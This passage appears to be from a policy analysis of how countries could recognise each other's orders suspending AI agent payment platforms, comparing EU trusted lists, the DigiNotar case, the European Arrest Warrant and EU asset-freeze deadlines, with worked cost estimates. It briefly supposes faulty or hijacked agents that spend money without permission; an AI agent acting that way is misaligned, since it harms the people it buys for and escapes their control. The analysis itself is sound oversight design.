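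### Recognising another country's revocations

A country that rejects all foreign revocation orders also loses their protection when an agent platform is hijacked. Governments therefore need a way to accept safety suspensions from abroad without accepting every foreign sanction.

The EU's trusted lists are a working model of cross-border revocation. Each member country publishes a signed list of the companies it has approved for services such as legally recognised electronic signatures, and the Commission publishes a signed index of the lists. When software in Portugal receives a signature from Estonia, it follows the index to Estonia's list and checks the company's status there. If Estonia withdraws a company's approval, Portugal doesn't have to make its own decision.

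For agents, each country could list the authorities that may order a suspension and publish those authorities' current orders. The orders would need a common identifier for each platform, because UPI and Pix do not use token requestor IDs. With one-minute updates, an order would reach verifiers abroad within about two minutes, as with a status list. If the receiving country first copied the order into its own list, the delay could double to four minutes, just within the five-minute target. The EU's existing lists can go up to six months between scheduled updates.

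Countries will sometimes want exceptions to a revocation. In 2011 an intruder used the Dutch certificate authority DigiNotar to issue false certificates, including one used to spy on Google users in Iran. Microsoft released an update that rejected all of DigiNotar's certificates, but held it back in the Netherlands for a week at the Dutch government's request, because government websites still depended on the certificates. The delay kept those websites working but left Dutch users without the update's protection in the meantime.

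### Agreed grounds and a deadline for confirmation

Countries could limit automatic recognition to a few technical grounds, such as a stolen issuing key, a hijacked platform or a model version that spends money without permission. The European Arrest Warrant similarly covers 32 categories of serious offence for which the country making the arrest does not check whether the act is also a crime under its own law. An agreement on agents should exclude sanctions and political speech as grounds. A government could describe a political order as a technical one, so each order should come with evidence that engineers abroad can test. However, a new kind of fault might not fit any agreed ground, and the order would then have to wait for each country's decision.

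Local confirmation protects sovereignty, but waiting for it before acting can take too long. Under EU rules on freezing criminal assets, an authority that receives an urgent order from another member country has 48 hours to decide and another 48 hours to act. Suppose 30% of the platform's 10 million agents depend on foreign issuers, and 3% of those agents are faulty. At the earlier rate of $500,000 of purchases a minute, these faulty agents would spend $4,500 a minute, or about $26 million in four days, compared with $22,500 in five minutes.

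The receiving country could instead suspend the agents immediately and let the suspension lapse unless a local authority confirms it within 24 hours. At 20 cents an agent, a mistaken order would cost the 3 million foreign principals $600,000 for that day. Suspending first would be worthwhile if the chance of a real fault exceeded 2.3%, assuming everything the faulty agents bought was unwanted, or about 19% if only a tenth of it was.

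| Arrangement | Delay before foreign issuers act | What the receiving country gives up |
|---|---|---|
| It decides first | Up to four days under the EU's rules for urgent freezes | Nothing |
| It suspends first on agreed grounds and must confirm within 24 hours | Minutes | Up to a day of control |
| It recognises every order automatically | Minutes | Control, until it stops recognising the foreign authority |

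The middle arrangement is the best compromise, but the law must make clear which order a bank should follow. In August 2025 Flávio Dino, a justice of Brazil's Supreme Court, ruled that foreign orders take effect in Brazil only with local approval. Shares in Brazil's largest banks fell the next day, because the banks might have to choose between breaking Brazilian law and losing access to dollars.

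A deadline also creates a weakness when many countries take part. If each of 30 countries has a 95% chance of confirming a justified order in time, there is a 79% chance that at least one will let it lapse. Faulty agents could then resume spending through issuers in that country. Card networks and merchants elsewhere should therefore be able to keep refusing those agents' payments until the local authority decides.
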